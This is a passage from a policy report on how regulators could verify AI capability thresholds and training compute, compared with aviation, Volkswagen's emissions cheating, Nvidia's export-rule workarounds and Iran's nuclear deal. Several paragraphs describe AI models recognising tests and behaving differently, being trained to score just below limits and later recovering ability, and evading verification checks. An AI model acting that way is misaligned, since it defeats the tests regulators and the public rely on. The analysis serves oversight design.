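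Some of the new rules are specific enough for a regulator to adopt. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that staff must pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. An inspector could trigger an alarm without warning and time the response. There is no comparable test for the claim that a model is unlikely to attempt harm. A law that required safety cases could therefore set fixed pass marks for containment and monitoring, but someone would still have to judge the argument about the model's intentions. Under OpenAI's proposal, an executive of the company that wants to continue would make that judgment.

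### A threshold based on prediction

InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. At the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not say who would enforce the limits.

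The suggested measure is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each successive token is one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better predictor scores lower. Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so it avoids the sudden saturation that made many benchmarks useless.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies because models can divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a document into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, while another divides it into 2,000 shorter tokens and has a perplexity of 4. They predict the document equally well, because 16¹⁰⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰⁰, yet a legal limit of 5 would treat them differently. Drafters could fix this by requiring every company to calculate the score per character on the same secret text.

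A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. A model could become much better at hacking after reinforcement learning without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time to encourage a common standard, but the figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

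## Technical tools for checking what was trained, tested and run

Any test result a developer supplies, such as OpenAI's perplexity figures, is hard to verify unless outsiders know which files and code produced it. Before relying on such a result, a regulator has to know how much computing went into training, which weights the training produced, whether the developer ran the test honestly on those weights, whether customers are using the same weights, and whether anyone has changed them since. The regulator also has to know that the developer did not train another model in secret.

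*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners and users of large computing clusters declare what they own and what they run. Inspectors would then check that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that known clusters did nothing else, and that nobody had a hidden cluster. Someone determined to break the rules would try to evade whichever check was least likely to catch them, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If three checks would each catch 95% of violations and a fourth would catch 20%, a violator who targets the fourth has about a 20% chance of being caught.

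### Computing used in training

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the training computation that developers report. It rated 20 hardware measures as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative.

The simplest check uses cloud companies' existing billing records. The protein-design model in the earlier example could use at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, that is about 2.1 million chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 87 days. An invoice for 4 million chip-hours would contradict the developer's declaration. Ansari rates billing records as deployable now, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that a developer owns.

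Electricity meters provide a separate estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so the protein model's training run would use about 2.7 gigawatt-hours. If the meter recorded 5 gigawatt-hours, the developer would have to explain the other 2.3 or so. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that the reading would not reveal what the chips were doing.

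Classifiers can estimate whether a computing job is AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In cooperative data centres, they have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who want to mislead them. Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. If one job in a hundred is AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others out of every 10,000.

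A meter inside the chip could count operations directly and sign the total. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. One proposed secure design would take up less than 1% of the chip's area. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough new chips would then take another four years to enter use.

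A chip register, which Ansari rates as near-term, would record who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors could check the location by sending the chip a message and timing its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years.

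### The weights that came out of training

Chip-hours do not identify a model, but a developer can identify one with a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string calculated from the weights file, and it reveals nothing about the file's contents. Finding a different file that gives the same string is practically impossible. The developer deposits the string when training ends, and anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string to check that it matches. The method is mature and costs almost nothing.

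A commitment shows that two files are identical, but not that they came from the declared training run. Inspectors can investigate this by repeating samples of the training. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The comparison must allow for small numerical differences, because chips do not always produce identical results.

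If a run has 1,000 intervals and the records for 5% of them are false, repeating 60 intervals gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one. This takes 6% of the original computing, or about $250,000 for the protein model's $4 million run. If only one interval were false, inspectors would have to repeat 950 to have the same chance. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a largely invented record than at finding one small error. Ansari puts these methods in the research category because nobody has proved them secure, and no system can yet apply them to a frontier training run at acceptable cost.

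Repeating the training also requires access to the developer's weights and data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build and guard together. Approved programs could examine secret files there, and only the verdict would leave the building.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so the developer would not have to hand over the files at all. The developer expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations that hold only if every step was correct, then produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy them. Producing the proof takes far more computation than checking it.

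*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for 14 model designs with up to 13 billion parameters. It times individual operations on synthetic data and adds up the results, without a complete training run. Each measured training step handled a single sequence of 512 tokens, which takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations for the largest design. The protein model's full computing allowance is 75 billion times that amount, so a zero-knowledge proof of a whole frontier training run is still a long way off.

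### Running the test honestly

Confidential computing lets a tester evaluate a model without seeing the developer's weights or showing the developer the test questions. The chip runs an agreed program in a sealed area that the chip's owner cannot read or alter, then signs a statement of what it ran and the result.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for testing models inside secure hardware. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the questions, and the hardware runs the test and signs the result for publication in a public register. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a model with publicly available weights. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has also used confidential computing in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

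Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand attacks by a capable state, as does the UN board. Ansari, citing work from 2025, also reports that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread across several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would. He considers it suitable for small, well-defined checks but not for certifying a whole frontier training run.

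Even with perfect hardware, there would be a difficult trade-off between confidentiality and good elicitation. Confidentiality is easiest to protect when both sides approve a fixed program that outputs only a pass or fail. Good elicitation requires testers to keep changing their methods in response to the model's failures, and Baker and colleagues note that letting people test this way makes secrets harder to protect. AI agents could do the work inside the secure hardware, but someone would still have to judge whether the agents had tried hard enough. The pathogen specification's 500 hours of expert elicitation would be much harder to certify than a multiple-choice exam.

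### The model that customers use

Once a model passes, the regulator needs to know that customers are getting the same weights. Under the scheme in *Attestable Audits*, a user's software could compare a signed statement from the server with the public register. Ansari rates signed statements from today's commercial hardware as near-term, but versions that could resist a hostile state still need research.

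A provider could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that such systems now exist for language models. Anyone can check a proof in a few milliseconds to a few seconds, but the computation needed to produce one is still the main obstacle.

Spot checks would take less work. If the provider commits to a record of every request and answer, an inspector can pick some requests at random and rerun them on the approved weights. Suppose the provider used a different model for 1% of requests, and rerunning a request always revealed the substitution. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such request, even if the service handled a billion requests a day.

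The inspector also has to know that the record is complete. Devices on the network cables between chips could make commitments about the traffic as it passes, which would stop the provider from substituting a different record later. Harack and colleagues think companies might design and install some verification devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, but that the difficulty, cost and timing of a large network-monitoring scheme are still uncertain.

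A new harness can add abilities to a model whose weights have already been certified, so a signed statement should identify the harness as well as the weights. The provider can do this for its own products. But when it sells access to the model through an API, customers write their own harnesses and run them on computers that the regulator does not monitor.

### Changes after approval

Changing a single parameter in the approved file changes its commitment, so any modification will be revealed if the server reports the commitment accurately. The law might still allow routine updates without a full new review if the developer could show what it had done.

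*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update used declared data and followed a stated policy. Proving each training step took about 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the update. Proving a 10,000-step update one step at a time would therefore take 47 to 87 hours. A laptop checked the final proof, which was about 4 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. The method is practical partly because it covers only fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

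This proof shows how the developer made one update. It does not rule out that the developer made other copies, or show that the updated model has the same abilities. After an update to the protein model, the regulator would still need to repeat the design trial.

### Facts about computing and facts about capability

Only the test itself measures what the model can do. The other checks concern the amount of computing or the identity of a file.

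| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Roughly how many operations the developer used | What the model can do | Billing records and power meters now; secure meters on chips after years of development |
| Tested weights | The file is the one the developer deposited and probably came from the declared run | Whether the model is dangerous | Commitments now; recomputation and full proofs still need research |
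| Honest running of the test | The agreed test gave the stated score on that file | Whether better elicitation would raise the score | A prototype and a pilot |
| Model in use | Customers receive the tested weights | What customers build around them | Near-term with cooperative companies; research needed against hostile states |
| Later changes | The file is the same, or an update followed the stated method | How an update affects the model's abilities | Commitments now; proofs for small updates in experiments |

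Baker and colleagues make the same distinction. Even if inspectors can confirm that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark, someone else has to establish that the rule prevents the harm it targets. Secure hardware can make a test result trustworthy, but the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a pause based on a limit on computing, partly because capability tests cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They would use a broad set of such tests to adjust the limit. For example, if a new model matched the best earlier one with a quarter of the computing, regulators could divide the limit by four. An imprecise test would do less harm when used to adjust the limit than when used to decide whether to exempt a particular model,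 and the proposal includes a substantial safety margin to allow for errors.

### Undeclared computing

These checks apply only to models and clusters that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how an international agreement could cover the rest. Such an agreement would have to keep monitored chips within the rules, track new chips, and find existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding undeclared chips to become impractical first, as better methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model.

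New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If an agreement tracked every new AI chip from the factory onward, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

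Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, provided nobody is trying to hide them. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's treaty would allow for a training run. Inspectors enforcing that treaty would therefore have to account for the chips rather than rely on spotting buildings.

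Researchers at Epoch AI have done part of this accounting. They traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They identified the buildings that house only 15%, though they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unexplained. They acknowledge that their detection limit comes from a single study using public information. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that hides its sites would make the task harder.

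People can report activity that instruments do not detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Independence is a generous assumption, since a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the others.

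### Why research is harder to check

Enforcing MIRI's treaty would also require checking that nobody is doing the AI research it bans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for making sure countries comply. Scher, who is also the treaty's lead author, leaves open exactly which research to prohibit.

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but research can take far less compute. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which examined the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the treaty's ceiling for a training run. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every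 cluster of this size.

Inspectors can compare a large training run with a numerical limit, but they would have to judge whether a small experiment was prohibited research or permitted work that used similar code. The research might also produce an idea that one person can remember, rather than a large file that inspectors could identify.

Thousands or tens of thousands of people can probably advance frontier AI today, so an authority could interview many of them and encourage them to report violations. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people and have fewer potential whistleblowers. But constantly monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring scientists.

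Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are useful, and this need also helps inspectors. Scher suggests reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters and stopping any that use unfamiliar methods relevant to frontier AI. Someone could still discover a better method in secret, but could not use it on the largest known clusters.

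Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best sources of information about secret projects. The SEC, America's financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare their work, Scher prefers AI tools that read code and monitor how people use models, then refer only suspicious cases to human inspectors. Even then, if a tool reviewed 100,000 legitimate code changes a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

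Some of Scher's measures would also require capability tests. An authority could restrict chips to running approved models that cannot do prohibited research, but Scher says nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Authorities could also test new models for improvements that the permitted computing power and methods do not explain. Scher would treat such an improvement as a reason to investigate, because developers cannot yet predict how much a change in training will improve a model.

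### National regulators and rival states

A national regulator can demand records, question employees, search offices and punish false statements. It can deter most companies without catching every violation. If a false report is worth $50 million to a developer and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, any penalty above $250 million makes lying unprofitable on average. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small to deter such a report, even if the state were certain to discover it.

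Ansari concludes that a domestic system could work mainly with tools that exist or are nearly ready. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, report large training runs and cut off customers who break the rules. Inspectors could visit data centres, and a court could decide disputed cases. The regulator would still have little control over computing in other countries, which matters more for a national pause than for a law that only requires reports.

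When rival states make an agreement, no court can force either government to open its files, and a government may be helping the company that breaks the rules. Each state would also worry that the other had supplied chips or inspection devices with hidden functions. A secret cluster could give one side a lasting lead, so a modest chance of discovery might not deter a state from building one. The measures that Ansari considers most useful for a treaty, such as secure meters on chips and proofs of training, mostly still need research.

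Under some proposals, chips would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licences. Ansari expects many governments to reject such a system if it let one country disable another's computers. Requiring several governments to agree before disabling a chip might make the system more acceptable, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Experts disagree about how soon the tools could be ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers could train large models efficiently across many small sites. Ansari expects the most important mechanisms on chips to take six to eight years or more, and estimates that at some point between 2032 and 2036 chip production could become too widely spread for governments to impose them. The estimates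 differ partly because Harack and colleagues also consider devices that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The UN board reports a wider range of expert opinion on hardware verification between states, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

These estimates come from published research and expert judgement, because no complete system exists to test against attacks by states. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around the hardware checks until there is substantial progress, and recommend pilot projects and adversarial testing. Ansari advises legislators to fund the missing tools instead of passing rules that assume those tools exist. A national law could require billing records, cryptographic commitments and inspections immediately, and add secure meters only after they had passed adversarial testing.

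## Measurable thresholds in aviation, car emissions, chip exports and nuclear inspection

Aircraft makers, car companies, chip designers and governments have all had reasons to satisfy measurable limits as narrowly as they could. Their conduct suggests what might happen to a capability threshold for AI once it became law.

### Rules about designs and rules about results

A design standard sets out what a firm must build, whereas a performance standard sets the result it must achieve and lets it choose the method. A specification of what an AI model must be unable to do is a performance standard. A limit on training compute is closer to a design standard, because it restricts how a developer makes the model.

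*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen American agencies. Participants valued performance standards because they let firms find the cheapest way to comply and adopt new technology without waiting for a new rule. They also noted that most regulators combine performance standards with design requirements. American rules for passenger trains, for example, require cars designed to crumple in certain places and set how much of the impact those places must absorb in a crash test.

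There is little evidence that performance standards work better. In 2003, Coglianese and Nash searched for systematic studies comparing the two approaches and found none. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese still called the case for performance standards largely "theoretical and conjectural".

Some standards fail because they measure too little. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes an American rule requiring child-resistant medicine bottles. Manufacturers complied with bottles that adults also struggled to open, so some people left them open, which put children at greater risk. Early airbags passed a test that used dummies the size of an average man, but endangered children and smaller adults.

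The workshop's most useful distinction for AI was between results that a regulator can measure and results that it has to predict. An instrument in a smokestack can record pollution continuously, but regulators cannot wait for nuclear meltdowns to measure how often they occur, so they rely on models of how an accident might happen. One participant warned that firms could use such models for "legitimate self-delusion", choosing data and assumptions that make their plans look safe.

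### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation requires the most demanding prediction of this kind. Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", or about one per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from America's aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Extremely improbable means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and the chance of at least one such failure is about 9%.

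Regulators based the number on accident records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's own systems. They therefore set a target of one serious accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

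A manufacturer would need three billion trouble-free flight hours to demonstrate that rate directly, by the arithmetic set out earlier, so it calculates the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two independent computers fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 50,000 hours. Both would fail in the same hour about once in 2.5 billion hours. The manufacturer can check the rate for one computer by running 100 of them for about two months without a failure.

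The calculation is invalid if one event can disable both computers, so the FAA treats failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. It also tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however reliable, and to design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. Under this guidance, numerical analysis supplements engineering judgement rather than replacing it.

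Boeing's 737 MAX showed how a manufacturer could avoid the strictest analysis without disputing the numerical threshold. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down, and in the original design it acted on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Boeing had classified a mistaken activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Under that classification, the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply.

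The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers later said they had not known about the change. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened oversight of delegated work. On Congress's instructions, the FAA's guidance now emphasises that applicants must document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

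An AI developer would have a similar opportunity if it could decide how dangerous a capability was. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company decides whether its model counts as High or Critical. A regulator should make or at least review that decision, and the developer should have to report any later change that might affect it.

Aviation rules also show how to handle properties that nobody can quantify. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for evacuation equipment because evacuations differ too much for it to define suitable scenarios for calculating how often the equipment would fail. The rule against text output in the protein-design example works the same way. For complex software, the FAA also looks at how the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked it, since a probability calculated from worn-out parts is little help in predicting programming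 mistakes.

The billion-hour figure does not carry over to AI. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how often a pump fails, and they can often separate two pumps so that one failure does not disable both. A general-purpose model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and nobody can list the hundred ways it might cause a disaster. The FAA also excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider, but deliberate misuse is among the main dangers of a capable AI model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that governments set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI through public deliberation, as experts did for aviation. It acknowledges that some uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive a rate.

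### Engines that recognised the test

Car exhaust seems much easier to regulate with a performance standard, because instruments can measure the pollution directly. The American limit that applied to Volkswagen's diesel cars was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Cars had to meet it in a laboratory, running on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.

Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise the laboratory emissions test. They ran cleanly in the laboratory but switched to a different mode on the road, where they emitted more than 40 times the limit, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. At 40 times the limit, a car allowed to emit 0.07 grams per mile emitted about 2.8. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago says some of the engines could not meet the limits without losing performance on the road.

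The deception lasted nearly seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments in the boot. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, and Coglianese and Nash report a judgment of $14.7 billion against the company.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already seen a similar case in the 1990s, when makers of heavy diesel engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged results from more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* says their engines passed, but allegedly changed the fuel mixture after some time on the open road. Coglianese and Nash put the excess pollution at more than a million tons and cite an estimate that it may have contributed to over 4,100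 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed in 1998 to pay $83 million.

Regulators eventually began testing emissions outside the laboratory as well. The EPA adopted a rule in 2005 for testing heavy diesel engines in use with portable equipment, but laboratory tests remained central to its approval of cars. Europe began requiring road tests for new car models in September 2017, alongside the laboratory test. Road results vary with traffic, hills and weather, so the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car with a limit of 80. A less predictable test is harder to cheat, but it needs a wider margin of error, and a manufacturer can deliberately design cars to emit more within that margin.

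An AI regulator could copy this approach by choosing new tasks after the developer has submitted its model and by checking samples of ordinary use. Some models can already recognise when they are being tested, as in the experiments described earlier. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, so investigators could find the code and hold people responsible. But a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, and an inspector examining its weights would find no line of code responsible for the behaviour.

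Sampling ordinary use would also reveal less about AI than about cars. A diesel engine that exceeds the emissions limit does so on most trips, so testing it on a few dozen trips will expose it. A model might give a million harmless answers for each one that helps somebody build a weapon. Inspectors who read a random 10,000 of those answers would have about a 1% chance of seeing the dangerous one, and might see it only after the user had the information he needed.

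### Chips built to fit below the limit

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule scored each chip by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

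Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a version of the much faster H100 with data exchange slowed in the same way, followed in early 2023. Both were legal, because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions.

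| Nvidia chip | Score | Data exchange, gigabytes a second | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

The H800's performance score was more than three times the level at which a chip with faster connections would have been restricted. Its slower connections made training harder but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work to reduce the effect of the lower data rate.

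The Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on data exchange. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, so that a designer could not avoid the rule by splitting a powerful processor into several small ones. Exporters of chips in a band below the main limit could avoid the normal licensing process only if they notified the government before shipping. The band started at a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a score of 2,368. The H20 calculates far more slowly than an H100 but has faster memory, which helps when a finished model is answering users. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them.

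Any competent laboratory can measure a chip's speed, so officials could check compliance with the 2022 rule without trusting Nvidia. The rule was an excellent specification in that respect, but its drafters chose the properties poorly. It restricted only chips that met two conditions at once, so Nvidia complied by giving up the one that mattered least to its customers. Tracking where chips go is much harder than measuring their performance, and smugglers have moved restricted chips into China.

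A capability threshold that applies only when a model meets several conditions would encourage the same response. Suppose a law covered models that can both find serious software flaws and work for 24 hours without supervision. A developer could make its product stop after 23 hours, and a customer could write a short program to restart it. Drafters should write the law so that any one dangerous ability is enough for a model to be covered, and require developers to report models that fall slightly below the limit. They also need a way to revise the limit in less than the year the Commerce Department took, because a developer can modify a model in days.

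The comparison with chips is imperfect because Nvidia knew each chip's score before manufacturing it. An AI developer cannot choose a model's abilities so exactly in advance, but it could train a finished model to do worse on the official tasks until the model scored just below the limit. The model might later recover its ability, whereas the H20's circuits permanently limit its speed.

### Iran's uranium

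Under the nuclear agreement of July 2015, Iran accepted numerical limits in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to at most 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The share is about 0.7% in natural uranium and 90% in a typical weapon. Iran could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at the 3.67% level, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. For ten years, it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.

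The negotiators chose these limits to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at a year or more. Before the deal, American officials had estimated it at two to three months. The AI pause proposal described earlier borrows this idea.

Anyone can use the physics of enrichment to check whether the limits fit the aim. International inspectors count 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough to make a bomb, and the permitted stockpile contained only 203 × 0.0367 = 7.4 kilograms. Iran would have had to get the rest from natural uranium, which takes much more work. If 0.3% uranium-235 remained in the waste from the natural uranium and 0.7% in the waste from the stockpile, producing the 25 kilograms would take about 4,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. At 0.9 units per centrifuge per year, 5,060 centrifuges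 can do about 4,550 units a year, so breakout would take just under a year. With a stockpile ten times larger, the same centrifuges could finish in about four months.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified compliance. They could visit the main enrichment plant daily, and they used seals, cameras and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They also monitored uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, so a secret plant would have needed its own hidden supply chain. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure gave it at most 24 days to comply. A quick clean-up was risky because uranium leaves particles on surfaces that inspectors can find long afterwards.

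The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the enrichment and stockpile limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, arguing that it was too weak and too short, and restored sanctions. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit on 1 July 2019 and the enrichment limit a week later. It announced both steps, and inspectors confirmed them almost immediately. Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

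The limits and inspections in the Iran nuclear agreement worked as long as both sides wanted it, but they could not make either side stay. An AI treaty would need the same political support. Its negotiators should also ask how far a country could advance its AI development in the months after leaving, because Iran's advanced centrifuges and accumulated knowledge made its new breakout time far shorter than the old one.

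Nuclear inspection is also easier for physical reasons. Uranium can be weighed, a country's supply is finite, and the same 300 kilograms cannot be in two buildings at once. Handling it can also leave radioactive dust, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives and delete the original without leaving any such residue. Chips are a closer equivalent to centrifuges, and inspectors could count them. But no formula converts a number of chips and a permitted model into the months needed to build a dangerous one, because the answer depends on research that nobody has done yet.

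Some researchers are more optimistic about borrowing from domestic nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below fixed thresholds, as nuclear operators do. These proposals avoid the problem of hidden material, but nuclear operators, unlike AI developers, can calculate risk from valves, pumps and reactor physics, much as aircraft makers do.

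### Tests without a physical theory

Physical theory lets a regulator draw conclusions about cases it has not tested. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that survives a crash at 100 kilometres an hour. Engineers expect it to survive the same crash at 60, because they understand how speed affects the forces on the car. Nobody has a similar theory of which changes to a request make it easier or harder for an AI model.

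Stanovsky and colleagues made 20 versions of each of 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark, changing only details such as punctuation and capital letters, and gave them to 11 models. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and one model's varied by as much as 20. Some models refused a request in one format and answered it in another.

The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and another AI model judged their answers. The experiment shows why passing one version of a test is weak evidence that a model will pass another, but it measured willingness to refuse, which is a propensity, so it does not show that tests of capability are equally fragile. Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating AI by use instead of relying on benchmarks, with a human expert overseeing it in high-risk work such as medical diagnosis, but this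 would do little about a model that a criminal uses at home.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) proposes regulating how companies manage risk. Each company would have to identify the harms its system might cause, plan how to prevent them, test the system, and keep records that outsiders could audit. Some evidence supports this approach. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to write prevention plans, and food-borne illness fell after food companies had to plan for hazards. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach to frontier AI.

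Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for some AI systems. They think an AI-assisted braking system could take the same test as any other brake, because it has one job and a regulator knows what counts as success. They expect such tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models. They would also allow fixed rules for well-defined risks alongside the management plans.

Regulators could reasonably require a management plan for developing general-purpose models in normal times. The plan would be poor grounds for exempting such a model from a pause, because a company can follow it faithfully and still fail to discover what its model can do. The protein-design model is more like the brake, but the regulator would still have to choose the restricted proteins and the laboratory stand-ins as carefully as the pass mark, because the developer will design its model around the ones it expects.

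## Whether courts and agencies could apply such specifications

A developer whose protein model failed the design trial would probably appeal, and an executive facing prison for breaking a pause would certainly fight the charge. Judges with little knowledge of AI would have to decide what the threshold meant and whether the system had crossed it. Courts have hardly begun to consider capability thresholds, so older cases about drugs, pollution and product standards apply only by analogy. Most of these cases are reasons to write a clear test into law, but several also show that the test would be slow to replace.

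### Fair notice

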